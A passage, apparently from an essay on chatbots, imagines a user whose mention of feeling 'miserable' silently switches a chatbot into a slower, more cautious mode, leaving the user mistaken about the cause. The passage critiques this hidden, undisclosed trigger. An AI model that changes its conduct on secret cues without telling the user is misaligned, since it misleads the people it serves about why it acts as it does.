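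The user with the sore back might encounter such a system on the same evening as the savage editor and the ship's doctor. They mention that the pain has made them miserable, and the next reply is slower, plainer and more cautious. They may think that the chatbot has finally dropped the doctor persona, or that their question about ibuprofen prompted the caution. If the word "miserable" triggered the change, both explanations are wrong, and the user will be puzzled when they next ask about a painkiller while in a better mood.
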